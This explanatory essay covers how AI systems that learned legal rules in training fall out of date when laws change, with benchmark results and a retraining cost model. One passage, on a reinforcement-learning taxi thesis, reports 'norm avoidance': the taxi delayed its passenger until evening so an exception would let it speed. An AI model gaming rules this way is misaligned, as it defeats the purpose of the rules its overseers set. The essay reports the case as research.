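# Keeping learned legal behaviour current when the law changes

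## What is learned legal behaviour, and how does the law change under it?

Learned legal behaviour is conduct by an AI system that complies with the law because of the system's training rather than because a programmer wrote the legal rule into it. A driverless car may stop at red lights because its developers trained it on many hours of driving in which cars did so. A chatbot may tell a tenant how to contest an eviction because its training texts included statutes, commentaries and forum posts on the subject.

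The law that a trained system has to follow changes when legislatures amend statutes, agencies issue regulations, or courts reinterpret either. The system's behaviour stays the same until someone updates it, so in the meantime it may break the law by doing what it learned to do.

A small change in German tenancy law illustrates the problem. Under section 574b of the German Civil Code, a tenant given notice to leave can object on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing, which in German law means a document with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 "text form" has been enough, which means a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email qualifies. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turned the amendment into a test question for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.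 In the question, a tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord rejects the objection because no signed letter arrived. The landlord's reason would have been valid two months earlier, but an email is now sufficient, so a model that had learned only the old rule would answer incorrectly.

### Two designs for a law-abiding system

The choice between writing legal rules into a machine and training it to behave lawfully predates today's chatbots. In a 2016 position paper, *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, Henry Prakken asked how self-driving cars, care robots or a refrigerator that enters into contracts by ordering food could obey the law when nobody checks each action. The conventional approach was to build a machine that cannot misbehave, or to verify its behaviour before release. Prakken expected this to work less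 well as systems became more autonomous, because developers could no longer foresee every situation.

In one of the designs he considered, the system reasons about how to behave lawfully. Engineers write the legal rules explicitly in a form that a program can process, and the program applies them to the situation at hand. Public administrations have long used such programs for social benefits and tax. The programs work well there, but they rely on an official who first puts the facts into legal terms and can override the result, and a car has no such official on board.

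Much of the law is also hard to handle this way, since legislators write in general terms such as "duty of care" and leave the rest to interpretation. Prakken illustrates this with *Riggs v. Palmer*, an American case in which a grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his share of the estate. The inheritance rules entitled him to it, but the court refused on the ground that nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. A program that held only the inheritance rules would have granted the claim. An exception for heirs who profit from their own wrongdoing would not have solved the problem, because the program would still have had to classify inheriting from a man one has killed as profiting from wrongdoing.

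The alternative is a system whose ability to behave lawfully is "acquired implicitly by training" on a large number of cases. Prakken thought that this might be enough for modest systems, but he suspected that training a robot that moves about in daily life this way could amount to solving the old problem of giving computers common sense. He also noted that machine learning had so far succeeded in law only in narrow fields, where the relevant factors were known and stable and courts had decided many cases fairly consistently. An amendment can change which factors are relevant, and on the day it takes effect no court has decided a case under it.

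Developers who train a system may still need to write the rules down. In Prakken's account, the rules move into the design specification, the document that describes what the system is supposed to do, and it "seems likely" that they need at least a semi-formal representation there, "for purposes of verification and maintainability". He does not argue the point at length, but the reasons are easy to supply. Without a written statement of the rules, testers have nothing to check the trained system against, and when a legislature changes a rule, developers have no record of which behaviour depended on it.

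However, correcting the specification does not by itself change how a trained system behaves. Suppose a legal assistant's specification includes an entry on how a tenant must object to a notice. On 1 January 2025 a developer could correct that entry in a minute. In a system of the first design, where the program runs on the represented rules, the correction would change what the system does. In a trained system, the entry only describes the behaviour the developers want, and the old behaviour continues until they retrain the system or correct it by some other means.

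### How training stores a rule

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that would have improved the output on the current example. In the first and longest stage, the model is trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. If that text repeatedly states that a tenant must object in writing, the model becomes likely to continue a sentence about tenants' objections with "in writing". The rule is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer cannot simply find it and delete it.

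Developers usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as legal questions with model answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training program adjusts it according to rewards and penalties. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine these methods. People and other AI systems judge a model's outputs against a list of specifications, which the developers usually write themselves, and training repeatedly adjusts the model so that its outputs fit the list better.

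Rewards, like texts, can go out of date. Suppose a developer trains a driving system in a simulator and penalises it whenever it passes a cyclist at less than one metre. The legislature later raises the minimum distance to a metre and a half. The car keeps leaving just over a metre because its training rewarded that margin, and nothing in its weights marks the margin as a legal requirement that might change.

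A language model's stored knowledge ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a paper on legal search, describes this as a limitation of all legal language models, including those specially trained on legal material, because their stored knowledge stays fixed at the cutoff while legislatures keep amending statutes. A late cutoff does not entirely solve the problem. If a rule changed shortly before the cutoff, the training data may contain a few texts that state the new version and decades of texts that state the old one. Prior and colleagues point to medical research in which models often gave outdated answers, apparently because older literature dominated their training texts.

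### How the law changes, and which date counts

A system's normative target is the body of legal rules it is supposed to obey at a given time and place. Legislatures change it when they enact, amend or repeal a statute, and agencies change it when they issue regulations under an unchanged statute. Courts change it without changing the text when they overrule an earlier decision or interpret the same words in a new way. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal system can also alter its own "rules of the game", for instance when a new law changes the rules of evidence at trial.

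Many new versions of a provision make no difference to anyone's conduct. Prior and colleagues therefore treated a change as substantive only if it affected such things as rights, obligations, deadlines, thresholds, amounts or which authority is competent, and they disregarded editorial corrections. In six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act, they found enough amendments after November 2024 for questions about single provisions, but too few for a further set of questions that each combined several provisions. This gives only a rough idea of the pace of change, because they were building a test rather than measuring legislative activity. Still, it suggests that an amendment to an established code invalidates a small part of what a system has learned and leaves the rest correct, so part of the difficulty is identifying what is no longer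 correct.

A change in the law also has several dates, which can be months apart. A legislature publishes a new rule on one day, and the rule applies from its commencement date, which is often later. The time between them is the notice period. A rule can also be in force before it applies. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025), a paper on representing legislation in databases, gives the example of a tax statute that is published and in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. The commencement date that matters to a taxpayer, or to tax software, is the one in January. The European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing legislation in machine-readable form, therefore has separate entries for entry into force and applicability. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that a system that merges them will cite a text that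 was on the books on the day in question but was not yet, or was no longer, the operative rule.

The fact date is the date of the conduct being judged, and it usually decides which version of a rule governs that conduct. If a tenant objected by email on 20 December 2024, the objection was invalid and remains invalid even if a court hears the dispute in 2026. Legal theorists express this by distinguishing between rules that are in force and rules that are applicable. As *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) explains, a rule that is no longer in force can remain applicable to events that happened while it was in force.

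Another test question from Prior and colleagues depends on this point. On 3 March 2017 a German police officer orders a blood sample from a driver he suspects of being drunk, and deliberately does not ask the judge on duty. The Code of Criminal Procedure began allowing the police to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases on 24 August 2017. The March order was therefore unlawful, and a model that applies the current text will get the answer wrong.

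Finding the fact date can take some legal judgement. A tenancy may last twenty years and include a contract, several rent increases, a notice and an objection, each with its own date. For section 574b, the date of the objection counts. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) makes the general point that one must identify the legally decisive event and relate it to the change in the law, as well as know the provisions and their effective dates.

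A more lenient criminal law, however, commonly applies to acts committed before its enactment, and some legal systems let a newer provision govern earlier events where it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights. Legislatures also write transitional provisions, which can preserve an old legal position for a time. A Korean amendment that took effect on 1 January 2015 changed the criteria for small and medium-sized enterprises, but its transitional provisions let firms that had qualified under the old criteria keep their status until 31 March 2018. Applying the new criteria alone would therefore misstate such a firm's status in 2016, even though they were in force then.

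Whether a system needs the old rules depends on what it does. Prakken observed that lawyers mostly apply the law to past cases, whereas an autonomous system has to decide whether what it is about to do is legal. A driverless car can therefore replace last year's passing distance with the new one as soon as the new one applies. A legal assistant has to keep the old written-form requirement, because disputes about objections from 2024 may continue for years. A software agent that works for a tenants' association might need both versions in one afternoon, the new one to send a member's objection by email and the old one to tell another member whether the email she sent in December 2024 had any effect.

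The source of a change also affects how much time developers have to prepare for it. Statutes usually come with some notice (in the tax example, about three months between publication and application), while court rulings usually come with none. The parties may know that a decision is due, but not what it will be, and the new reading may also apply to earlier conduct.

### Law as a target for AI

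Some researchers see the law's capacity to change as a reason to build AI systems around it. Their proposals belong to the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their users, developers or society intend. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as producing text, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They want agents to follow the law in general, whatever it happens to be, and they distinguish this from the older idea of hard-coding a fixed set of legal commands and "perhaps occasionally" updating them.

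The main argument for choosing law over a company's own list of values is legitimacy, since in a democracy the law comes from institutions that answer to the public. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds practical advantages: law comes from a small set of recognised sources, its prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

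Kolt and colleagues also argue that developers who aim at the law have a target that is updated "automatically", because legislatures and courts revise the law in their ordinary work as social and economic conditions change. The public has some say in these revisions. A specification that a company writes for its own model changes only when the company revises it.

This seems right as a claim about the target, but a system aimed at the target won't necessarily keep up when it moves, and Kolt and colleagues do not suggest otherwise. They count getting AI systems to take in "frequent and potentially substantial changes" among the open technical challenges, and they note that developers will have to keep revising both the legal materials they use to improve a system and the tests they use to check it. O'Keefe and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that today's leading models can already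 read statutes without translation into code and can search for legal sources online, and they infer that future agents will be able to find the applicable law, follow relevant changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. But this is a forecast about what agents will be able to do, and they acknowledge that present training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will follow the law.

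An instruction to obey the law is different from knowledge of what the law is. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. That instruction stays current because it refers to whatever the law is at the time, but a model's knowledge of the law goes out of date. A model could follow the instruction faithfully and still apply the tenancy rule of 2024, because that is the rule it learned.

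The proposal is also easier to carry out for some laws than for others. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about foundational rules, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and are unsure how far agents should have to follow more specialised ones. The core of the law against murder or theft rarely changes in a way that would leave a trained system out of date. Filing requirements, tax thresholds and traffic rules change more readily, and compliance checkers, legal assistants and driverless cars deal with such rules every day.

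Learned legal behaviour lags behind changes in the law. The update lag is the time from a rule's commencement date until the deployed system follows the rule. Staleness is the state of a system that still applies a superseded rule. On 1 January 2025, the normative target of every legal assistant in Germany changed without any change to the weights of the underlying models.

The harm from stale advice depends on the direction of the change. A tenant who follows it and posts a signed letter loses very little, because the letter also satisfies the looser requirement of text form. A landlord who follows it may treat a valid emailed objection as void. If the legislature had instead tightened the rule, from email to signed letter, a tenant following stale advice could have lost the objection altogether.

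## How far out of date do deployed systems fall?

A single amendment invalidates only a small part of what a system has learned, but amendments add up. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measures this on one of the Thai research group's own tests, a set of 3,729 questions on the Civil and Commercial Code that used the statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the set's citations were out of date when compared with the current code. One of the outdated sections concerns the age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act changed in 2025.

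The share grows with time. The group also checked 156,650 Thai court decisions, some from the 1930s. Half of them cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. But an amendment does not always change the answer. In 759 test cases the court had relied on a section that still exists but has been amended, and in 331 of those the amendment changed only the wording.

A system whose knowledge is two years old will therefore answer most legal questions correctly, so a test of ordinary legal questions would hardly reveal that it is out of date. Only nine of the 53 published tests of legal AI that the group examined recorded which version of a statute the correct answer relied on. To measure staleness, researchers have to choose questions whose answers differ under the old and new law.

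### Amendments after the cutoff

Prior and colleagues, who wrote the question about the tenant's emailed objection, built a test in this way. The language model Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions from successive versions of the same German provisions. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer checked the drafts and kept 312. They rejected a question if, for example, both versions of the rule led to the same result.

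Of the 312 questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the knowledge cutoffs of the models tested. Another 113 involve facts governed by an older version of a provision, where the current text gives the wrong answer. The remaining 84 also concern older law but require several provisions. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, and the cap is now €1.5 million, so applying the current cap would award the company €200,000 too much.

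Each model answered in four settings: from memory alone, with web search, and with two versions of a system that retrieved only the text in force on the fact date (version-filtered retrieval). The two versions used different methods to find the relevant provisions, but their results on the post-cutoff questions did not differ significantly.

A second Gemini model graded every answer between 0 and 1 on its conclusion, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. To check the grading, a legal expert independently marked 192 answers, and the two sets of marks correlated well (0.85). Agreement was lowest on whether an answer had cited the right provisions.

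The table shows how often answers to the 115 post-cutoff questions earned full marks. It gives both figures where results differed between the two retrieval settings.

| Model and setting | Conclusion | Reasoning | Version applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, memory only | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, version-filtered retrieval | 83% | 46–50% | 73–75% |
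| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory only | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, version-filtered retrieval | 83–87% | 50–51% | 70–71% |

Without sources, neither model produced any answers with fully correct reasoning. Average marks for reasoning and version, a less demanding measure, were a little better, at about 0.1 out of 1 for Claude and 0.2 for ChatGPT. Web search helped Claude far more than ChatGPT. Both models chose whether to search, which may explain part of the difference. Even when given the right text, the models reasoned flawlessly in only about half of their answers, so not every error in the table comes from outdated knowledge.

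### How far to trust the German figures

In the memory-only setting, the models were instructed to answer solely from the legal texts provided and to return a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient, but they received no texts. A model that followed these instructions to the letter would have refused every question. Claude refused 22 of the 115 and ChatGPT refused none. Excluding refusals, Claude reached the right conclusion in about 30% of its answers instead of 24%, which is still poor. Prior and colleagues remark that the models rarely signalled uncertainty. This is true of ChatGPT, but Claude refused almost one question in five, and a refusal is safer for a tenant with a deadline than a confident answer based on an outdated rule.

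Many of the questions also have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an objection was valid, and a model could get half of those right by guessing. Prior and colleagues conclude that the 40% score overstates ChatGPT's performance. The score also suggests that the model was not simply guessing. The examiners had kept only questions on which the old rule leads to a different result, so a model that applies the old rule should do worse than guessing, and both models did. The comparison is rough because not all of the questions were yes-or-no.

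These percentages do not measure how often users get wrong answers, since all 115 questions depend on a rule that had changed. A French test shows how strongly the choice of questions can affect such figures. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven models 209 questions about past tax rates and thresholds. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory and 2.7% when given the current tax code. But the researchers had dropped every question that any of the models had answered correctly in four earlier attempts, and almost every question whose answer still appeared in the current text. Both scores are therefore low largely because of how the questions were selected. The more informative result is that the same models scored 98.3% when given the versions of the code that applied on the dates in question.

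The Thai group measured the damage on real court cases and found it much smaller. They gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) the sections that the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. They graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thailand's Bar Council uses for its examinations. With the current text, the models scored 0.45 points lower where an amendment had changed the relevant rule and no lower where it had changed only the wording. Where the legislature had since repealed a provision, the current law had no replacement text to give the models, and they scored 0.79 points lower.

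The outdated or missing text seldom reversed a verdict and mostly weakened the reasoning, probably because each Thai case draws on at least three provisions. The changed provision does not always decide the outcome in those cases, whereas it always does in the German questions. The better models in the group lost more than the weaker ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute this to the better models relying more closely on the text they receive, and expect the loss to grow as models improve.

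The models in the German post-cutoff test are also old by now. Newer ones were probably trained on text about the tenancy amendment, but they have cutoffs too, and legislatures have kept amending statutes since. The German test measures the error rate at one moment, so it gives little information about how long the update lag is. However, a minimum lag is easy to calculate for one rule. Prior and colleagues consulted their database of statutes in December 2025, and a model whose answers still required a signed letter from the tenant at that point was more than eleven months out of date.

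On 13 November 2026 the Thai leaderboard ranked 33 models on 500 decided cases. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.19 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.90. A tool that searched the law in force on the day of the decision added less than half a point to each of these scores. The best open-weight model scored only 3.92 without the tool. In about 70% of the cases, the court had cited law that has since changed, so the leading models evidently retain a good deal of superseded law.

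That does not show how the models would handle a rule that changed after their training cutoff, because most of the cases are much older than the models. Thai judgments are also public, so the training data may have included some of them.

### Old facts and newer law

A legal assistant can also make the opposite mistake by applying a newer rule to facts that an older one governs. On the German questions about a single older provision, three stronger models reached the right conclusion from memory 50% (ChatGPT-5.2), 35% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 37% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time. Version-filtered retrieval raised accuracy to 73% for ChatGPT and about 80% for Claude, but only to between 44% and 50% for DeepSeek. Web search raised Claude's accuracy to 64%, barely improved DeepSeek's, and slightly lowered ChatGPT's.

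The questions that combined several provisions were harder. The models answered 43%, 26% and 27% of them correctly from memory, and Claude answered between 74% and 79% correctly with retrieval.

Recency bias is a general preference for newer law. To test for it, Prior and colleagues split the questions on older law at 30 October 2014 and compared the marks for earlier and later facts. The models scored about 0.05 out of 1 higher on the later ones, but the difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was between 0.20 and 0.24. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour fresh pages, and they describe their evidence for a bias inside the models as mixed.

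However, their comparison is indirect. Superseded law governs the questions on both sides of the dividing date, so a model that always applied the current text would fail equally on both.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tested this more directly and found a very strong preference. It used almost 52,000 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several statutes in 2021, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, but courts were still deciding disputes about earlier events. The courts applied the new Code in half of the judgments and the old statutes in the other half.

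Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and had to name the governing provisions without search. An answer earned credit only if both the provision and its version matched the court's. All nine scored above 70% where the new Code applied and below 25% where the old law did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Code to a case that an earlier statute governed.

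Language models seem to default to the law of the years just before their training cutoff. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* tested whether models could recite Chinese provisions as they stood at various times between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to their cutoff, and worse on both earlier and later ones. This may explain why models apply newer law to disputes about older events and also apply outdated law where the legislature has since changed it.

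### What happened to classifiers in wartime Ukraine

Developers train language models on texts from many decades at once, which makes the effect of old training data hard to isolate. The effect is clearer in classifiers, simpler programs that sort documents into categories. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, trained classifiers to identify a case's outcome from the text of the Ukrainian court decision. These classifiers count words and pairs of words and learn how strongly each one indicates a particular outcome.

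He trained a separate classifier on court decisions from each of three periods: before the war, the years after Russia annexed Crimea, and the full-scale invasion. Then he tested each classifier on all three periods. The table gives the share of cases each one got right.

| Trained on decisions from | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 86.5% | 76.3% | 58.6% |
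| 2014–2021 | 83.2% | 83.7% | 64.5% |
| 2022–2026 | 79.5% | 80.4% | 69.3% |

The pre-war classifier lost 27.9 percentage points when it moved from cases of its own period to cases from the invasion. Ovcharov tested seven language models on a similar task without giving them any examples, and their scores were all within about nine points of one another. On these figures, the age of the training data mattered more than the choice of model. The loss was much smaller in the other direction. The classifier trained on wartime decisions got 79.5% of the pre-war cases right, only 7 points below the classifier trained on pre-war decisions.

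Ovcharov attributes the asymmetry to new law adding to the old without replacing it. After the invasion, Ukraine added new offences to its Criminal Code, such as collaboration and aiding the aggressor state, and martial law altered procedure. But the courts kept applying the pre-war statutes alongside the new ones. Decisions from 2022 onwards therefore contain both old and new law, while a classifier trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013 has no collaboration cases in its training data.

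The 27.9-point drop overstates the effect of old training data. Wartime cases were harder for every classifier, and even the one trained on them got only 69.3% right. That is 17.2 points below the pre-war classifier's score on pre-war cases, so only the remaining 10.7 points come from training on old decisions. The fair comparison is between that 10.7-point loss and the 7 points lost when a classifier trained on newer cases is tested on older ones. Older training data still does more harm than newer in every pairing of periods, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline figures.

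Two large language models, both released well after the invasion began, also did 22 to 29 points worse on wartime cases than on pre-war ones, which again suggests that the wartime cases themselves were difficult. Ovcharov reports 5,000 training decisions for each period, but the collection he published contains only 2,610 from before the war, a discrepancy that remains unexplained.

It is also unclear how much of the shift came from changes in the law. Prosecutions for desertion multiplied because the country was at war, and these cases would have differed from a classifier's training data even if the legislature had changed nothing.

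New offences accumulate, but the German tenancy amendment replaced an existing requirement. Both kinds of change are common. Of the 1,031 Acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amended or repealed existing statutes and the rest were new. An outdated system will miss a duty that has been added and apply a rule that has been replaced as if it were still in force.

### Stale answers and stale conduct

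All of these studies grade what a system writes in reply to a question or a document. A stale answer states or relies on a superseded rule. Stale conduct is action that follows one, such as sending an email when the law now requires a signed letter. The two often occur together, but not always. An agent might explain the new requirement correctly and still send the email because it uses a saved template. An agent with outdated knowledge may also act lawfully because somebody has updated its filing software.

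There is good evidence that a model can have learned a rule and still fail to apply it. The nine models that did badly on older Chinese cases also took two short multiple-choice tests. In the first, they had to identify whether a provision came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute, and they were right between 88% and 100% of the time. The second covered when the new Code applies to earlier events, and they all scored above 80%. The tests had only 50 and 16 questions, and guessing would have earned half marks on the first. Still, the models scored below 25% on actual cases, and that gap is too large for missing knowledge to explain most of it.

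A reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity helped, even though it didn't say which version of the law applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from about 2% to a little over 10%. Letting the models reason for longer without the reminder had mixed results. It raised GPT-5.4's score from about 2% to about 24% and helped three other models less, but it left Claude and Gemini roughly unchanged and made two of the Qwen models worse. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* concludes that the models settle too quickly on the law they have learned best.

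How much a model seems to know also depends on the form of the question. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history of Chinese statutes. The best model could tell whether a given version was in force on a given date 93% of the time. When the models had to name the version in force themselves, the best score was 61%.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026), a study of how well models understand Taiwanese law, reports that an earlier benchmark on statutory amendments, LawShift, found that models fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites experiments by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon answers they had previously got right, although a clear statement of when the old information stopped applying helped the larger models. An agent working with a company's files will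 find many old checklists and memos, few of which include such a statement.

These experiments grade written answers, and systems may do worse when they act. A model answering an exam question about tenancy law can see that the law matters, but an agent asked to "let my landlord know that I object" has to think of the formal requirement by itself. If models apply the right version more often after a reminder, they may well apply it less often when the task doesn't mention law at all. A driving system that has learned to leave cyclists just over a metre produces no written answers to grade.

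A test of conduct would give an agent the same ordinary task shortly before and shortly after a law takes effect and compare its behaviour. Repeating the test every day until the behaviour changed would measure the update lag directly, in days. None of the studies described here does this.

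## Why is retraining slow and costly?

Training is only one part of the update lag. Before training, someone has to notice the change in the law, work out what it requires of the system, and produce new examples or rewards. Afterwards, the developer has to check that nothing else has broken, approve the new version, and release it.

### From the statute book to the road

The driving system in the earlier example learned to leave cyclists just over a metre. When the legislature publishes the new minimum of a metre and a half, the developer may not hear of it at once. A company whose cars drive in thirty states has to follow thirty legislatures, as well as state transport agencies and many city councils, and most of what these bodies publish has nothing to do with cyclists.

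Once someone has noticed the amendment, lawyers and engineers have to agree on what it means for the car. They must decide, for example, whether the distance runs from the wing mirror or from the body. They must also decide whether the car has to stay behind the bicycle for as long as it takes if the road is too narrow to leave a metre and a half without crossing a solid centre line. A human driver can deal with such questions as they come up, but engineers need the answers before training starts, because the training program has to calculate whether each simulated pass earns a penalty. No court has interpreted the new rule yet, so the lawyers may have to guess, and a wrong guess means repeating the later steps.

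Some of the developer's old examples are now wrong. A recording of a car passing a cyclist at 1.2 metres used to show lawful driving and now shows an offence. Someone has to find such recordings, remove or relabel them, and produce new recordings of lawful passes, probably in a simulator, since few drivers have had time to adopt the new distance. For a legal assistant, people have to write or check new questions and answers. This can take a lot of work. In the German test described earlier, human reviewers threw out more than half of the 697 questions drafted by a language model.

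The cost of retraining depends on how much of the system the developer trains again. A short round of fine-tuning costs far less than repeating the first stage of a large language model's training. But fine-tuning can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so the developer may need to check the model more carefully afterward.

Those checks have to go beyond the amended rule. A car that leaves cyclists more room also moves further into the oncoming lane or spends longer behind them in traffic, and either change could cause new violations. The tests need correcting too, because a test written last year will pass a car that leaves 1.1 metres, which is no longer enough. The company's safety staff, and in some fields a regulator, then have to approve the retrained system, and its release usually starts with a small part of the fleet. If a problem appears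 at any stage, the work goes back several steps.

### Why a new rule needs new practice

In trial-and-error training, or reinforcement learning, the system never reads the rule, so a new rule means a new penalty and new practice.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, describes a small system in which each part of this process is visible. A simulated taxi learns to collect and deliver passengers, while a separate program, called the judge, holds the traffic rules and their exceptions in explicit form. One rule forbids stopping on the road, but taxis are exempt unless there is a parking space nearby.

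During training, the judge checks the result of every move and reports any violation. For each action in each situation, the taxi keeps separate running estimates of the expected reward and the expected violations. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz kept the two estimates separate because, if violations only reduced the reward, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for breaking the law.

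He illustrates the choice with a taxi approaching a customer in a city, where the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is parking nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Suppose the taxi is driving at 50 and the city lowers its limit to 30. The taxi's estimate for driving at 50 is still zero violations, so it keeps driving at that speed. Correcting the rule in the judge doesn't change this by itself, because the judge is not used for driving once training is over. Alcaraz recommends removing the stakeholders' rule models from the deployed system, since those models may contain a company's private information.

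If training resumes with a corrected judge, the direction of the change determines how fast the taxi adapts. In Alcaraz's experiments, each new experience moved an estimate 5% of the way towards the new result. After the city lowers the limit, one penalised drive at 50 raises the estimate for driving at that speed from 0 to 0.05 violations. This is worse than zero, so the taxi switches to 30 in that situation.

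If the city instead raises the limit to 70, the estimate for driving at 70 has to fall from 1 to nearly 0. Leaving aside any violations later in the trip, the taxi would have to drive at 70 about 59 times to bring the estimate below 0.05. But because its estimate of a violation is high, the taxi tries that speed only when it acts at random, which in the experiments was about one move in ten. With four possible actions, 59 tries would take roughly 2,400 visits to the same situation. Even then, under the strict selection method, the taxi would choose an action whose estimate was exactly zero over driving at 70. Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant method that ignores small differences, which would help here but also lets the taxi commit an occasional violation for a higher reward.

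The system also has to find another way to do its job under the new rule. In one experiment, a taxi could collect one passenger on the road, which was illegal, or another at a parking spot. Its average reward fell early in training because it learned to avoid the first passenger before it discovered the second. The reward recovered only with further training.

Alcaraz ran two million learning steps in about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, but the taxi's world was a grid of only 100 squares. Each attempt ended after at most 60 moves, so the taxi made at least 33,000 attempts. A developer could hardly let a real car practise a new traffic rule that many times, and would need a simulator realistic enough that what the car learned there would also work on the street.

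The same experiment produced an unintended habit. The rules excused a late taxi from the speed limit in the evening, and this version of the simulation did not penalise the taxi for waiting while empty. The taxi therefore learned to delay collecting its passenger until evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A test that only counted violations would have missed it, because the taxi broke no rule.

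In the thesis, an operator can still make some changes after training. The operator can mark a rule as "on", so that it applies without exceptions, or "off", so that it does not apply, or can let the usual exceptions decide. This works because rules are marked at random during training, so the taxi learns how to respond. In a further experiment, the speed limit was marked "on" 10% of the time, and the taxi learned to comply. But Alcaraz notes that modifying a rule or adding a new one after training is "not feasible", because the taxi has never practised with it.

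The switches could handle the suspension of a rule or the loss of an exception if the developer had foreseen that change and trained for it. They could not change a figure in a rule, such as from one metre to a metre and a half. An intruder who gained control of the switches could also turn a rule off. Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive rules without switches, but any change to those rules would then require retraining.

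### How often to retrain

Much of the work on a new version costs about the same however many rules it updates, because the developer has to test the whole system and release it in stages each time. Collecting several changes and training once therefore saves money, but the system follows outdated rules until then. A simple mathematical model gives the best compromise between saving money and keeping the rules current.

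Let a run cost K dollars, including tests and release. Relevant changes arrive at a rate of r per day, and each stale rule costs c dollars per day, for example in fines or in compensation for wrong advice. The developer freezes the training data every T days and releases the new version L days after each freeze. A change that takes effect at a random moment then waits T/2 days on average for the next freeze, and another L days for the release. On average r(T/2 + L) rules are stale at any time, and the total cost per day is

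K/T + rc(T/2 + L).

A longer interval lowers the first term, K/T, but raises rcT/2. Multiplied together, these two always give Krc/2, whatever the interval, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting K/T equal to rcT/2 gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2K/(rc)).

Retailers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock.

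Suppose a retraining run costs $200,000, a relevant legal change arrives every ten days (r = 0.1), each stale rule costs $1,000 a day, and release takes 60 days. The best interval between runs is then √4,000, or about 63 days, and about nine rules are stale on average. The table compares this interval with others.

| Days between runs | Cost of runs per day | Cost of waiting for the next run | Cost of waiting for release | Total per day | Stale rules on average |
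|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $6,670 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $14,170 | 7.5 |
| 63 | $3,170 | $3,150 | $6,000 | $12,320 | 9.2 |
| 126 | $1,590 | $6,300 | $6,000 | $13,890 | 12.3 |
| 365 | $550 | $18,250 | $6,000 | $24,800 | 24.3 |

The exact retraining interval matters little near the optimum. Retraining half as often as the formula recommends raises the total by only 13%, but waiting a year doubles it.

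The cost of waiting for release, rcL, is the same in every row because it does not depend on T, so no schedule can reduce it. Even if runs were free and the developer started one every day, about six rules would be stale at any time, because training, testing and approval would still take 60 days. In this example, halving the release time would save $3,000 a day, while halving the price of a run would save about $1,850.

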